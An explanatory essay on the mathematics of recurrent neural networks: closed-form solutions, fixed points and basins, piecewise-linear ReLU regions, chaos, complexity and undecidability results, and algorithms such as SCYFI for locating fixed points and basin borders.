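# Why trained recurrent networks are hard to analyse mathematically

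## Recurrent networks, training, and what a closed-form description is

A recurrent neural network computes its next hidden state from its current hidden state and the current input, using the same weights at every step. The hidden state is a list of numbers, one per unit, and it is all that the network carries from one step to the next. Engineers use recurrent networks on speech, text and other sequential data, and neuroscientists use them to model circuits in the brain. Most of these networks get their weights from training. A trained network can do very well at tasks that involve weighing evidence, remembering and deciding, even though nobody can write down the path its hidden state follows or explain in a few lines why its answers are right. Size is only part of the reason, since much of the difficulty already appears in networks with one or two units, which are small enough to work through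 by hand.

### The update, and what training fixes

The simplest recurrent network follows two lines of algebra:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t))

y(t) = V h(t)

x(t) is the input at step t, and h(t) is the hidden state. W is a square table of weights in which the number in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j's current value affects unit i at the next step. U holds the corresponding weights for the inputs. The function f acts on each unit separately. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. V, the readout, turns the hidden state into the output y(t). *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural computation, gives the same two equations with a constant added to each. The network starts from some h(0), usually all zeros, and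 the first equation is applied repeatedly. The resulting sequence of hidden states is called the trajectory.

Suppose the task is to report whether a stream of numbers has a positive total. Training starts from random weights. Each cycle runs the network on many example streams and combines its errors into one number, the loss. Backpropagation through time then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, treating the time steps as layers of one deep network that all share their weights. Training adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

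In this standard setup the loss depends only on the outputs, so any weights that give the right outputs satisfy it equally well, whatever the hidden state does. As Sussillo and Barak explain in *Opening the Black Box*, training specifies the function to perform but not how to perform it. Barak's laboratory page at the Technion, *Reverse engineering trained networks*, compares this to knowing roughly how evolution works without knowing the biology of a particular organism. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) describes networks that learned the logical AND of two inputs with different internal dynamics, including one that settled down when the inputs matched and oscillated when they differed.

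### Networks that somebody designed

A designer works in the opposite direction, from a mechanism to the weights. The Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, stores patterns of +1s and −1s. For each pair of units, the designer multiplies their values in every pattern, adds up the products and uses the total, up to a scale factor, as the weight between them. Units that have the same value in most patterns therefore get a positive weight, which pushes them toward the same value. Because the weights are symmetric and the units update one at a time, an energy function of the network's state can never increase, so the network must settle into a stable state. The designer knows this before running the network, and also knows that the scheme breaks down at about 0.14 patterns per unit.

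*AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes an even simpler design. The network reads two numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one. It has two ReLU units, and all ten of its hand-written weights are +1 or −1. After the first number, x₀, the two units hold max(x₀, 0) and max(−x₀, 0). After the second, x₁, they hold max(x₁ − x₀, 0) and max(x₀ − x₁, 0). The readout subtracts one from the other, which gives the first position a score of x₁ − x₀ and the second position a score of x₀ − x₁. The higher score always belongs to the smaller number, so three lines of arithmetic prove that the accuracy is exactly 100%. A trained network of the same shape makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 pairs. ARC found the hand-written weights by analysing the trained ones.

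Design also works for somewhat larger networks. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a task in which the solver must write the weights of a recurrent ReLU network that imitates a given state machine, a device that moves between a few listed states as it reads symbols. The smallest version uses 31 units for a machine with 5 states and 8-bit words. In most instances the solver submitted the weights without ever running the network, and gave a bound on the rounding error that held for every input.

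A designer must know a mechanism before building a network around it. According to *full-FORCE* (2017), designed networks are easy to understand but tend to have simpler dynamics than real neurons, which is a drawback when modelling a brain. Trained networks can instead have more complicated dynamics than those seen in neural recordings. Many studies combine the two approaches by using "hints" during training to steer a network towards a mechanism the researchers have in mind.

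### A recurrence with an exact solution

Now drop the function f and keep one unit and one input:

h(t+1) = a h(t) + b x(t)

This is the linear integrator. Start it at h(0) and write out the steps. The first gives h(1) = a h(0) + b x(0). Put that into the next and multiply out: h(2) = a² h(0) + a b x(0) + b x(1). Each further step multiplies everything already there by a and adds one fresh term, so

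h(t) = aᵗ h(0) + b [x(t−1) + a x(t−2) + a² x(t−3) + … + aᵗ⁻¹ x(0)].

The state is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the weight of an input depends only on its age. With a = 0.98, an input 100 steps old keeps 0.98¹⁰⁰ of its original weight, or about 13%. With a = 1, every input keeps its full weight, so the state is a running total. With a = 1.02, an input 100 steps old counts about seven times as much as a new one, and the state grows exponentially.

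Holding information for a long time therefore requires a to be very close to 1. In the brain, a circuit called the oculomotor integrator does this to hold the eyes in position between movements. According to *A geometric method for eigenvalue problems with low rank perturbations* (2017), a single neuron loses the effect of a brief input in about 5 milliseconds, while the whole circuit has a time constant of about 20 seconds, some 4,000 times longer. With time steps of 5 milliseconds, that means a ≈ 0.99975. Lowering a by one percent would cut the time constant to about half a second. Real circuits do fail this way. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) reports that drugs that weaken the feedback between the neurons make the integrator leaky.

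A linear network with many units is hardly harder to analyse than one with a single unit. The matrix W replaces the number a, and W multiplied by itself t times replaces aᵗ. Most matrices have a full set of eigenvectors, directions along which the matrix only stretches or shrinks a state, by a factor called the eigenvalue. (Complex eigenvalues also add a rotation.) Along each eigenvector, the network behaves like a separate one-unit integrator with the eigenvalue in place of a. Even training can be tractable. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) trained linear networks to add up random noise. They found that, with small initial weights, a few equations describe the learning by tracking a single eigenvalue as it separates from the rest.

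Linear updates can also be computed faster in parallel. Two linear updates in a row are equivalent to one, so a parallel computer can merge a million steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after about 20 rounds.

### What one tanh does to the formula

Put the tanh back around the same update. Three steps now give

h(3) = tanh(a tanh(a tanh(a h(0) + b x(0)) + b x(1)) + b x(2)).

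The linear version simplified because multiplication by a distributes over addition. Tanh does not, so each step adds another nested tanh that can't be expanded. Past inputs also no longer have fixed weights, because the effect of each input depends on all the others. In the linear integrator, a small change in an old input changes the present state by an amount that depends only on the input's age. With tanh, each later step multiplies that effect by a(1 − h²), where h is the state that step produced. A large input that drives h close to 1 makes this factor nearly zero, which almost erases the effect of earlier inputs.

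Whether such a nested expression counts as a closed form is partly a matter of convention. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) notes that mathematicians have no universally agreed definition. For its own purposes, it accepts finite expressions in standard functions and excludes limits, implicit definitions and numerical root-finding. Chow's *What is a closed-form number?* proposes a stricter definition, under which a number is closed-form if it can be produced by finitely many uses of arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. Every hidden state in the nested expression meets that definition if the weights and inputs do, because tanh can be written using exponentials and arithmetic. But the expression for h(100) is a hundred layers deep, and evaluating it requires the same computation as running the network. The useful requirement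 for a recurrent network is that a closed-form solution give the hidden state at any time directly, without running the steps in between. The formula with aᵗ meets this requirement, but the nested expression doesn't.

Without inputs, a network's state might follow h(t+1) = tanh(1.5 h(t)). Starting at 0.1, it goes to 0.149, 0.220, 0.318 and 0.444, and reaches 0.853 after ten steps. It is approaching a resting state, which is a solution of h = tanh(1.5 h). The solutions are zero and about ±0.859. The equation can't be rearranged to isolate h, because h appears both inside and outside the tanh, so a computer has to find the two nonzero solutions numerically, by guessing and correcting.

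A cleverer formula almost certainly doesn't exist. Write u for 3h and the equation becomes eᵘ(3 − u) = 3 + u, a polynomial relation between a number and its exponential. Chow cites a theorem by Ferng-Ching Lin that no nonzero solution of this type of equation has a closed form if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no algebraic relations beyond the obvious ones. It remains unproved, and D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still assume it in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*. If it holds, a run that starts at 0.1 has a closed-form value at every step but converges to a limit with no closed form.

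The same equation appears in the theory of magnets, where h is the magnetisation and 1.5 corresponds to two thirds of the critical temperature. Barsan and Kuncser (2017), in *Exact and approximate analytical solutions of Weiss equation of ferromagnetism*, give an exact solution using a "generalised Lambert function", but this function is defined as the solution of an equation of this kind. They call it inconvenient for practical purposes and compute actual values with a root-finding routine. They get 0.907 at 0.6 of the critical temperature and 0.710 at 0.8, and the 0.859 found here lies between those values.

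There is reason to doubt that any general method can skip the steps of a nonlinear network. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that are "complete" for P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. If a parallel computer could always compress these networks' steps into a few rounds, as it can for linear networks, it could do the same for every problem in P, which complexity theorists generally assume is impossible. The proof requires numbers whose digit count grows with the length of the input. With much shorter numbers, the steps can be compressed, though less than in linear networks. The result also concerns only the worst cases in the class, so a particular trained network may well have a shortcut, though someone would still have to find it.

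### Fixed points, and what happens near them

Without a formula for the whole trajectory, we can still study where trajectories go. A fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged, such as the three resting states above. It is stable if nearby states return to it, which for one unit depends on the slope of the update at that point. At zero the slope of tanh(1.5 h) is 1.5, so a small displacement grows by half at each step and zero is unstable. At ±0.859 the slope is about 0.39, so each step removes about 60% of a small displacement and both states are stable. If the coefficient were below 1 instead of 1.5, zero would be the only fixed point and every run would converge to it. *Siewert solutions of transcendental equations, generalized Lambert functions and physical applications* (2017) identifies this change in behaviour, which occurs at exactly 1, with the temperature at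 which a magnet loses its magnetism.

Two units allow something new:

h₁(t+1) = tanh(h₁(t) + 0.5 h₂(t))

h₂(t+1) = tanh(0.5 h₁(t) + h₂(t))

Here is a run from the state (0.5, −0.4).

| Step | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.400 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.291 | −0.149 | 0.142 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.214 | −0.003 | 0.210 | 0.217 |
| 3 | 0.209 | 0.103 | 0.312 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 0.255 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.050 |

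The difference halves at each step while the sum grows by nearly half. Left alone, both units end up at 0.859.

Those two rates are eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the update. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i's next value per small change in unit j's current value. At the state (0, 0), where tanh has slope 1, the Jacobian is just the weight matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0.5s off it. Its eigenvalues are 1.5, for equal changes to both units in the same direction, and 0.5, for equal changes in opposite directions. In a network that updates in steps, nearby states move toward a fixed point along directions whose eigenvalue has size below 1 and away from it along directions whose eigenvalue has size above 1. The origin is therefore a saddle, a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. At (0.859, 0.859)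 tanh is much flatter and the eigenvalues drop to about 0.39 and 0.13, so this fixed point and its mirror image at (−0.859, −0.859) are both stable.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end at the same stable state. Here the basins are easy to find. The two quantities inside the tanhs add up to 1.5 times the old sum, and applying tanh to each preserves the sign of their total because tanh is increasing and symmetric about zero. States with a positive sum therefore converge to (0.859, 0.859), and those with a negative sum converge to (−0.859, −0.859). The border between the basins is the line where the sum is zero, and states on that line converge to the saddle.

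Replacing the update by its Jacobian, or linearisation, is an approximation, and Sussillo and Barak explain when it is accurate. Near any state, the motion has three parts: a constant drift, a part proportional to the displacement, and nonlinear terms that depend on the displacement's square and higher powers. At a fixed point the drift is zero, and for small enough displacements the proportional part is much larger than the nonlinear terms. Far from a fixed point, neither need be true. Their two-variable example, like the one above, has a saddle at the origin between two stable states. However, it runs in continuous time, where states return to a fixed point if the eigenvalues' real parts are below 0, rather than if their sizes are below 1.

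In a trained network with hundreds of units, nobody can read off the fixed points like this, so researchers usually search for them numerically. The structure they find may also be messier than one a designer would build. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which requires holding two numbers in memory. A designer might build a flat sheet of stable fixed points, one for every pair of numbers. The trained network also had a sheet, but with only two exact fixed points. The rest of the sheet consisted of slow points, which are states that the update changes only slightly. The drift was too slow to matter during a trial, which lasted about 30 seconds.

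### Five kinds of description

These difficulties remain even with complete data. Someone with a trained recurrent network on a computer has every weight, can read every unit at every step, and can repeat any run exactly or change one number and run it again. A neuroscientist, by contrast, sees only a fraction of the cells in a circuit and few of the connections. Testing the network on sampled inputs measures how often it is right, but doesn't explain why and gives little information about rare inputs that the sample missed. Researchers who want more than the test score can aim for five things. The table shows what each would be for the two-unit network, if its task is to remember whether the sum of its starting values was positive.

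| Description | What it lets a reader predict | For the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-form solution | The hidden state at any chosen step, without the steps before it | None: the tanhs nest |
| Reduced equation | What many units do, from a run of an equation in a few variables | Once the difference has died away, both units follow c(t+1) = tanh(1.5 c(t)) |
| Map of fixed points and basins | Where a run will end, given where it starts | A positive sum ends at (0.859, 0.859), a negative sum at the mirror image |
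| Stated algorithm | The output on a new input, from a procedure that a person can follow without the weights | Report the sign of the starting sum |
| Accuracy derived from the weights | How often the output is right over a whole range of inputs, without testing any | 100%, since no update changes the sign of the sum |

ARC calls the last of these a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for the network's accuracy that someone deduces from its structure instead of measuring it on samples. An estimate can be crude. For a network that picks one of ten numbers, 10% is a legitimate first guess before any analysis. ARC usually tests whether the estimate comes as close to the true accuracy as random sampling does with the same amount of computing, and this standard is hard to meet. In a trained network with 432 weights, ARC worked out what several of the units compute, which is a good part of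 a stated algorithm, but still could not turn it into an estimate that matched sampling.

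## Piecewise-linear networks, which can be solved region by region

Tanh is hard to work with because it curves everywhere. A ReLU, which computes max(0, z), bends only at zero, and on either side it is as simple as the linear integrator. A recurrent network made of ReLUs is therefore linear within each region of its state space and has a closed-form solution there. The analysis becomes difficult only when the network's state crosses from one region to another.

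### How ReLUs divide the state space

Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, write the network in this form:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + W max(0, z(t)) + b

Here z(t) is the hidden state, a list of M numbers, and the max acts on each number separately. A is a diagonal matrix that carries part of each unit's value over to the next step. W holds the weights on the ReLU outputs, and b holds a constant for each unit. An external input would add another term, but a steady input only changes b.

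Each ReLU is either on, when its z is positive, or off. Let D be a table with a 1 on the diagonal for every unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The update becomes

z(t+1) = (A + W D) z(t) + b.

As long as no unit switches on or off, D stays the same and the network is linear, apart from the constant. M units have 2ᴹ possible on/off patterns, and each pattern holds in its own part of the state space, called a linear region. With two units, the regions are the four quadrants of a plane. Ten units give 1,024 regions, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

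Some designs have far fewer regions. Eisenmann and colleagues also use a version in which H ReLUs act on weighted combinations of only M state variables. Each ReLU makes one flat cut through the state space, and H cuts through M dimensions produce at most C(H,0) + C(H,1) + … + C(H,M) regions, where C(H,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of H. Ten cuts across a plane make at most 56 regions, rather than 2¹⁰ = 1,024. (The same counting helps with low-rank networks, covered later.) An almost-linear network keeps the ReLU on only P of its M units and leaves the others linear, so it has 2ᴾ regions however large M is.

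### The formula inside one region

Pick a region and write L for its matrix A + W D. Split the starting state into eigenvectors of L, so that z(0) = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + …, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues. Then

z(t) = k₁λ₁ᵗv₁ + k₂λ₂ᵗv₂ + … + (I + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) b.

The first part is the same as for a linear network. The second part arises because each step adds the constant b, which L then multiplies at every later step. If L doesn't have a full set of eigenvectors, a few terms also contain powers of t, as Eisenmann and colleagues show, but the formula still gives the state at step 1,000 without computing the 999 before it.

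Unlike the linearisation of a tanh network, it is also exact across the whole region, right up to the border.

When the state crosses into a new region, L changes, and the formula has to be restarted with the state at the crossing split into the new region's eigenvectors. If we knew the sequence of regions the run visits, this would give an explicit expression for any z(t). But the region at step 7, for example, depends on the signs in z(7), which depends on all the regions before it. Finding the sequence usually means running the network, which already computes the states the formula would give.

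Sometimes the order is obvious, though. Consider one unit with

z(t+1) = 1.8 z(t) − 2.3 max(0, z(t)) + 1.

The slope is 1.8 to the left of zero and 1.8 − 2.3 = −0.5 to the right. If the run starts between −1.25 and 0, it follows z(t) = −1.25 + 1.8ᵗ(z(0) + 1.25) until it crosses zero. It crosses at the first step for which 1.8ᵗ(z(0) + 1.25) exceeds 1.25, and this step can be found with a logarithm. For a start at −1.2, the solution is t = 5.5, so the run crosses at step 6. The actual run is −1.2, −1.16, −1.09, −0.96, −0.73, −0.31, 0.45. Once the state is positive, the next value is 1 − 0.5z, which lies between 0.5 and 1, so the state stays positive. From the crossing step s onwards, z(t) = 0.667 + (−0.5)ᵗ⁻ˢ(z(s) − 0.667), so the two formulas together give the state of this nonlinear network at every step.

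### One unit is enough for chaos

Now change one weight, from −2.3 to −3.6:

z(t+1) = 1.8 z(t) − 3.6 max(0, z(t)) + 1

These weights are hand-picked for illustration rather than trained. The slope is now 1.8 on the left and −1.8 on the right, so the update is 1 − 1.8|z|. Each piece has one fixed point. On the right, z = 1 − 1.8z gives 1/2.8, or about 0.357, and on the left, z = 1 + 1.8z gives −1.25. Both are unstable, because a small displacement from either grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step.

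A run that starts below −1.25 or above 1.25 goes to minus infinity. Every run that starts strictly between them eventually enters the interval from −0.8 to 1 and stays there. It almost never settles into a fixed point or a cycle, because any cycle inside the interval is unstable for the same reason as the fixed points. A run that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.82, −0.476, 0.143, 0.742, −0.336, 0.395 and so on, with no repetition that would simplify the analysis.

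Suppose we measure the starting state with an error of one millionth. The error grows by a factor of 1.8 per step while the true and predicted runs are on the same side of zero. It reaches about 0.001 after 12 steps and 0.13 after 20. After about 24 steps it is of order one, comparable to the width of the whole interval, and the prediction is worthless. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to tiny differences chaos when the run stays within a bounded region, as it does here.

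What happens to the formula? Let s₀, s₁, s₂ be +1 or −1 according to the sign of the state at steps 0, 1 and 2. Then

z(3) = 1 − 1.8s₂ + 1.8²s₂s₁ − 1.8³s₂s₁s₀z(0).

The run from 0.1 has signs +, +, −, which gives the correct value, z(3) = −0.44 + 5.832 z(0) = 0.143. This line is correct for every start between 0 and 0.247 and wrong outside that range. For a start at 0.3, it gives 1.31, but the network reaches 0.69. The formula for three steps is therefore a list of lines, each with its own range of starting states. On the interval from −0.8 to 1, there are 2 lines for one step, 4 for two, 7 for three, 13 for four and 24 for five.

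The list has to keep growing at about that rate. After t steps, every line in it has a slope of size 1.8ᵗ, but its output has to fit in an interval of length 1.8. Each line can therefore apply over a range no wider than 1.8/1.8ᵗ, so covering the interval takes at least 1.8ᵗ lines. That is more than 1.3 million lines for 24 steps and more than 10²⁵ for 100 steps. Looking up the right line for 100 steps is no easier than running the unit 100 times, which takes 100 multiplications.

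This is a good reason not to expect a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that none exists. There is a shortcut if 1.8 is changed to 2 and −3.6 to −4, and the unit starts between −1 and 1. The unit is still chaotic, and the number of lines now doubles at every step. But the lines all have the same width and zigzag regularly between −1 and 1, so a single formula covers them: z(t) = 2d − 1, where d is the distance from 2ᵗ(1 + z(0))/2 to the nearest even number. For z(0) = 0.1 and t = 2, that expression is 2.2, which is 0.2 away from 2, so z(2) = −0.6. Running the unit step by step gives the same result, with z(1) = 0.8 and z(2) = −0.6. With 1.8, the lines have unequal widths and no longer follow this regular pattern.

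### What no general method can do

Complexity theory gives fairly strong evidence that ReLU networks in general have no shortcuts, not even ones that are hard to find. As the previous section explained, merging the steps of a linear network in pairs takes few rounds. Merrill and colleagues make this precise by translating the network into a circuit of logic gates. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates in which each gate needs the previous one's output, and it corresponds to the time a parallel machine needs. For an input of length n, a linear recurrence needs a depth of about log n, times a slowly growing correction that amounts to a factor of 3 at practical lengths. For inputs of 64,000 to a million symbols, log n is 16 to 20. The same depth applies even if the matrix changes with the input at each step, as in the linear recurrent layers of some recent language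 models.

With ReLUs in the update, a recurrent network can store a stack of symbols in the digits of one number. If a unit holds 0.271, dividing by ten and adding 0.5 puts a 5 on top of the stack, giving 0.5271. Multiplying by ten and subtracting 5 takes it off again. A small ReLU network can do both, and it can also read the top digit if the encoding leaves gaps between the possible values. A few such stacks are enough to imitate any computer program, and Merrill and colleagues use them to get a recurrent network to solve a P-complete problem. NC is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of reasonable size whose depth is a fixed power of log n. Unless NC = P, no fixed power gives such circuits enough depth to simulate all networks of this kind.

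The proof needs such long numbers (polynomial precision) because the stack grows. It also uses an update with several layers of ReLUs, which is more general than the single layer above. If the numbers have only about log n digits, a depth of about (log n)² is enough. At the input lengths above, that is 256 to 400 rounds, compared with 16 to 20 for log n.

Even with short numbers, a simple task separates the two kinds of network. The input is a list of arrows between numbered points, sorted by starting point, with at most one arrow leaving each point. The network must decide whether the path from one given point reaches another. A nonlinear network can store its current point and update it whenever the next arrow starts there. Merrill and colleagues trained several architectures on graphs of up to 100 points, and all did well at that size. On graphs of up to 300 points, only the nonlinear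 recurrent network stayed close to perfect. So trained networks can have the extra power too, not just networks whose weights a theorist sets by hand, although this task was chosen to require it.

The idea of computing with digits is much older. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with at most a proportional slowdown. About 1,000 units are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program it is given. An earlier version of the result, in Siegelmann (1991), uses saturated-linear units, which output 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. The difference of two ReLUs, max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1), gives the same output, so any such network has a ReLU counterpart with twice as many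 units.

Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always answer them correctly, and so are the corresponding questions about networks that can imitate any program. The best known is the halting problem, and its counterpart here is whether a run from a given state ever reaches another given state. Questions about all runs at once can also be undecidable, even though they don't depend on following one particular computation. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, showed that no algorithm can take the weights of an arbitrary saturated linear system and always determine correctly whether every run converges to zero, or whether every run reaches zero exactly after finitely many steps, a property called mortality. Both questions are also undecidable for continuous piecewise-linear systems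 with just three variables. According to Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2000), in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, the convergence question is undecidable with only two variables if the update may jump at the borders between regions.

That sounds devastating for anyone who wants a map of fixed points and basins, because "everything converges to zero" is about the simplest map there could be. But undecidability, like P-completeness, concerns the worst case in an architecture, and it leaves open what can be proved about one trained network. The one-unit examples are a small illustration: −2.3 gives a complete solution and −3.6 gives chaos, in the same architecture. The proofs also rely on numbers with unlimited digits. A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a network on it has finitely many states, and checking them all would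 settle any of these questions in principle. (In practice this is no help. A hundred units with 32 bits each have up to 2³²⁰⁰ states.)

There is also some evidence that trained networks tend to be easier than the worst case. Merrill and colleagues point to a method that runs a nonlinear network in parallel by making a linear approximation of the whole run and repeatedly correcting it. For predictable systems this takes about (log n)² rounds. The chaotic unit above is not predictable, but a network that has learned to hold a decision steady against noise may well be. Eisenmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of regions that trained networks visit soon levels off, far below the number available. If a network visits only a few dozen regions, it is practical to examine them all.

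### Finding fixed points and cycles exactly

Inside a region, a fixed point satisfies z = L z + b, which is a system of linear equations. If I − L is invertible, the only solution is z* = (I − L)⁻¹b, and it is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in the region whose L was used. Both solutions for the chaotic unit meet this condition, since 0.357 is on the right and −1.25 is on the left. If the constant is −1 instead of 1, the right-hand equation gives −0.357 and the left-hand one gives 1.25. Each solution is then on the wrong side of zero, so both are "virtual" and the unit has no fixed point.

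One finds cycles the same way, except that one has to guess a region for every step. To find a cycle that alternates between right and left in the chaotic unit, one applies the right-hand piece, then the left-hand one, and sets the result equal to the starting state: z = 1 + 1.8(1 − 1.8z). The solution is z = 2.8/4.24, or 0.660, and the next state is −0.189. The first state is positive and the second is negative, as guessed, so this is a real cycle.

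With M units and a cycle of k steps there are about 2ᴹᵏ guesses, and checking them all soon becomes impossible. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCYFI ("Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points"), an algorithm that usually avoids this. It solves the equations for a random choice of regions. If the solution is virtual, it next tries the regions where the solution actually lies. After too many failed attempts, it restarts from new random regions. In ten-unit networks, searches from many different starting regions converged on the same few regions within a handful of iterations.

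In two-unit networks, the number of guesses SCYFI needed to find a cycle grew in proportion to the cycle's length, even though the number of possible guesses quadruples with each extra step. Larger networks are harder to test because nobody can produce the full list of fixed points to compare against. The researchers therefore built networks around one known fixed point and counted the guesses SCYFI took to find it. With weights of a size typical for trained networks, the count grew roughly with the square of the number of units. For a well-behaved group of networks with small weights, it barely grew, following the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of units. Networks with unnaturally large weights needed more guesses.

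These are measurements on examples, and little theory supports them. The proofs of fast convergence cover two special families of weights. In one of them, every candidate fixed point lies in the same region, so SCYFI needs at most two iterations. For an arbitrary network, the only guarantee is that random restarts will eventually begin in every region. With 20 units, it takes about 4.8 million restarts to have a 99% chance of having begun in a given region. A fixed point that SCYFI reports is exact, up to rounding, and can be checked by running the network for one step. But when SCYFI stops finding new fixed points, there may still be others.

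Exact fixed points also help explain why training sometimes goes wrong suddenly. A single linear unit with slope a and constant b has its fixed point at b/(1 − a). With b = 1 and a = 0.9, the fixed point is at 10, and raising a by 0.001 moves it by 0.1. With a = 0.99, it is at 100, and the same change in a moves it by 11. As a approaches 1, the fixed point goes to infinity, and so does the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with a. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that, in networks of any size, the gradient goes to infinity when a stable fixed point or cycle disappears to infinity. They also prove that the gradient goes to zero when a fixed point or cycle touches the border of a region and changes its character there. A unit needs a slope near 1 to hold information for long, so networks that learn to remember have to train close to the value at which the gradient goes to infinity.

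Eisenmann and colleagues saw the first kind of event in a network they trained on the voltage of a rodent neuron. The network had 6 state variables, 20 ReLUs and 272 parameters. Partway through training, it was already producing fairly good spikes when the loss jumped and its state began diverging to minus infinity. Using SCYFI, they traced this to a fixed point or cycle vanishing to infinity. By the end of training, SCYFI found a stable cycle of 39 steps that corresponds to the neuron's regular spiking. They put the number of regions in this network at 2²⁰, about a million, but the cutting formula shows there can be at most 60,460.

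### Borders between basins

To work out which starting states lead to which fixed points, one needs to know the borders between basins of attraction as well as the fixed points themselves. These borders usually consist of the states that converge to a saddle, called the saddle's stable manifold. In the two-unit tanh network, the border was the line where the two units sum to zero, which was easy to spot because of a symmetry that trained networks rarely have.

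The 2025 algorithm of Eisenmann and colleagues constructs the border piece by piece, starting from a saddle that SCYFI has located. In the saddle's own region, the border is flat and spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have size below 1. The algorithm samples points on this flat piece and runs the network backwards, which moves the points away from the saddle and into neighbouring regions. There it fits a new flat or curved piece through them and continues from that piece into the next regions.

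Running a network backwards is difficult because the previous state is (A + W D)⁻¹(z(t) − b), where D depends on which units were on in that unknown state. The algorithm first assumes that the previous state was in the same region as z(t), computes it, and runs one step forward to check that the result is z(t). This assumption is usually right. If it isn't, the algorithm tries the region where the computed state landed, then switches individual units on or off until the forward step gives z(t).

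All of this assumes that every state has only one possible predecessor, in other words that the update is invertible. The chaotic unit breaks the assumption, because 0.5 and −0.5 both lead to 0.1. As a result the border of its bounded basin consists of two separate points: −1.25, which is a fixed point, and 1.25, which jumps onto it. An algorithm that spreads outwards from −1.25 would miss the other one. Eisenmann and colleagues argue that invertibility is reasonable for networks that imitate physical systems in continuous time, since such systems can usually be run backwards. To enforce it, they add a penalty to the loss during training that keeps the determinants of the region matrices positive. Applying the penalty to 1% of the regions was enough to make almost the whole network invertible, with little effect on accuracy. (For less well-behaved networks they also describe a slower fallback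 method that tracks clouds of points.)

But this is a serious restriction for anyone analysing a network that has already been trained. With ReLUs, the simple update from the previous section is not invertible if any unit is ever off, because all negative values become zero. This applies to the three small ReLU networks in the next section. Discarding information is also useful for a network that makes decisions, and this tends to conflict with every state having a unique past.

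Where the assumption holds, the analysis can measure how far each stable state is from the border of its basin. One network had 15 units, 6 of them with ReLUs, and had learned a simple two-choice decision task. SCYFI found two stable fixed points, one for each choice, with a saddle between them. The border between their basins consisted of several flat and curved pieces in 15 dimensions. The fixed points were about 0.34 and 0.32 away from it, so the two choices were about equally robust to disturbance. A second network, with 25 units, simulated a cortical neuron that can either rest or spike. Its resting state was 1.2 away from the border and its spiking cycle never came closer than 2.3, so a small disturbance is more likely to start the spiking than to stop it.

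A state exactly on the border should converge to the saddle, so Eisenmann and colleagues tested their computed borders by sampling states from them and measuring how close the runs came to the saddle. They combined this with the same measurement for random states into a score whose ideal value is 1. The borders scored 0.95 for the decision network and 0.76 for the neuron. The pieces of the border are exact in principle but approximate in practice, especially where they curve, because the algorithm fits curved pieces through sample points.

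In a chaotic network, a border may fold back on itself infinitely often, and no finite list of flat and curved pieces can then describe it. The algorithm can still help detect chaos, because it also traces a saddle's unstable manifold, the set of states that move away from the saddle. If the stable and unstable manifolds cross at a point other than the saddle itself, a classical theorem of Smale and Birkhoff implies that the network is chaotic, which makes long-term prediction hopeless. The algorithm also has to visit all 2ᴾ regions in the worst case, and it can't find the border of a saddle that SCYFI missed.

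### Networks with as few regions as possible

If the number of regions makes these networks hard to read, one option is to train almost-linear networks with a small P, since P directly limits the number of regions. But a small P makes training unreliable. A network with three ReLUs may be able to do a task, yet training may rarely find the weights for it.

In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) first ask how few regions a network needs to reproduce Q separate fixed points. Each region contributes one system of linear equations, which has a single solution if I − L is invertible, so a region can then contain at most one fixed point. The network therefore needs at least Q regions. P ReLUs make at most 2ᴾ regions, so P must be at least log₂ Q, rounded up. For example, five fixed points need at least three ReLUs.

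The proof assumes that the fixed points are isolated, that none lies exactly on a border, and that the run visits their regions. The condition on I − L also matters, because a perfect integrator with a = 1 and no constant leaves every state unchanged, so a single region holds infinitely many fixed points and the bound does not apply. The bound can also be too low, because a network may need regions without a fixed point to move the run from one place to another.

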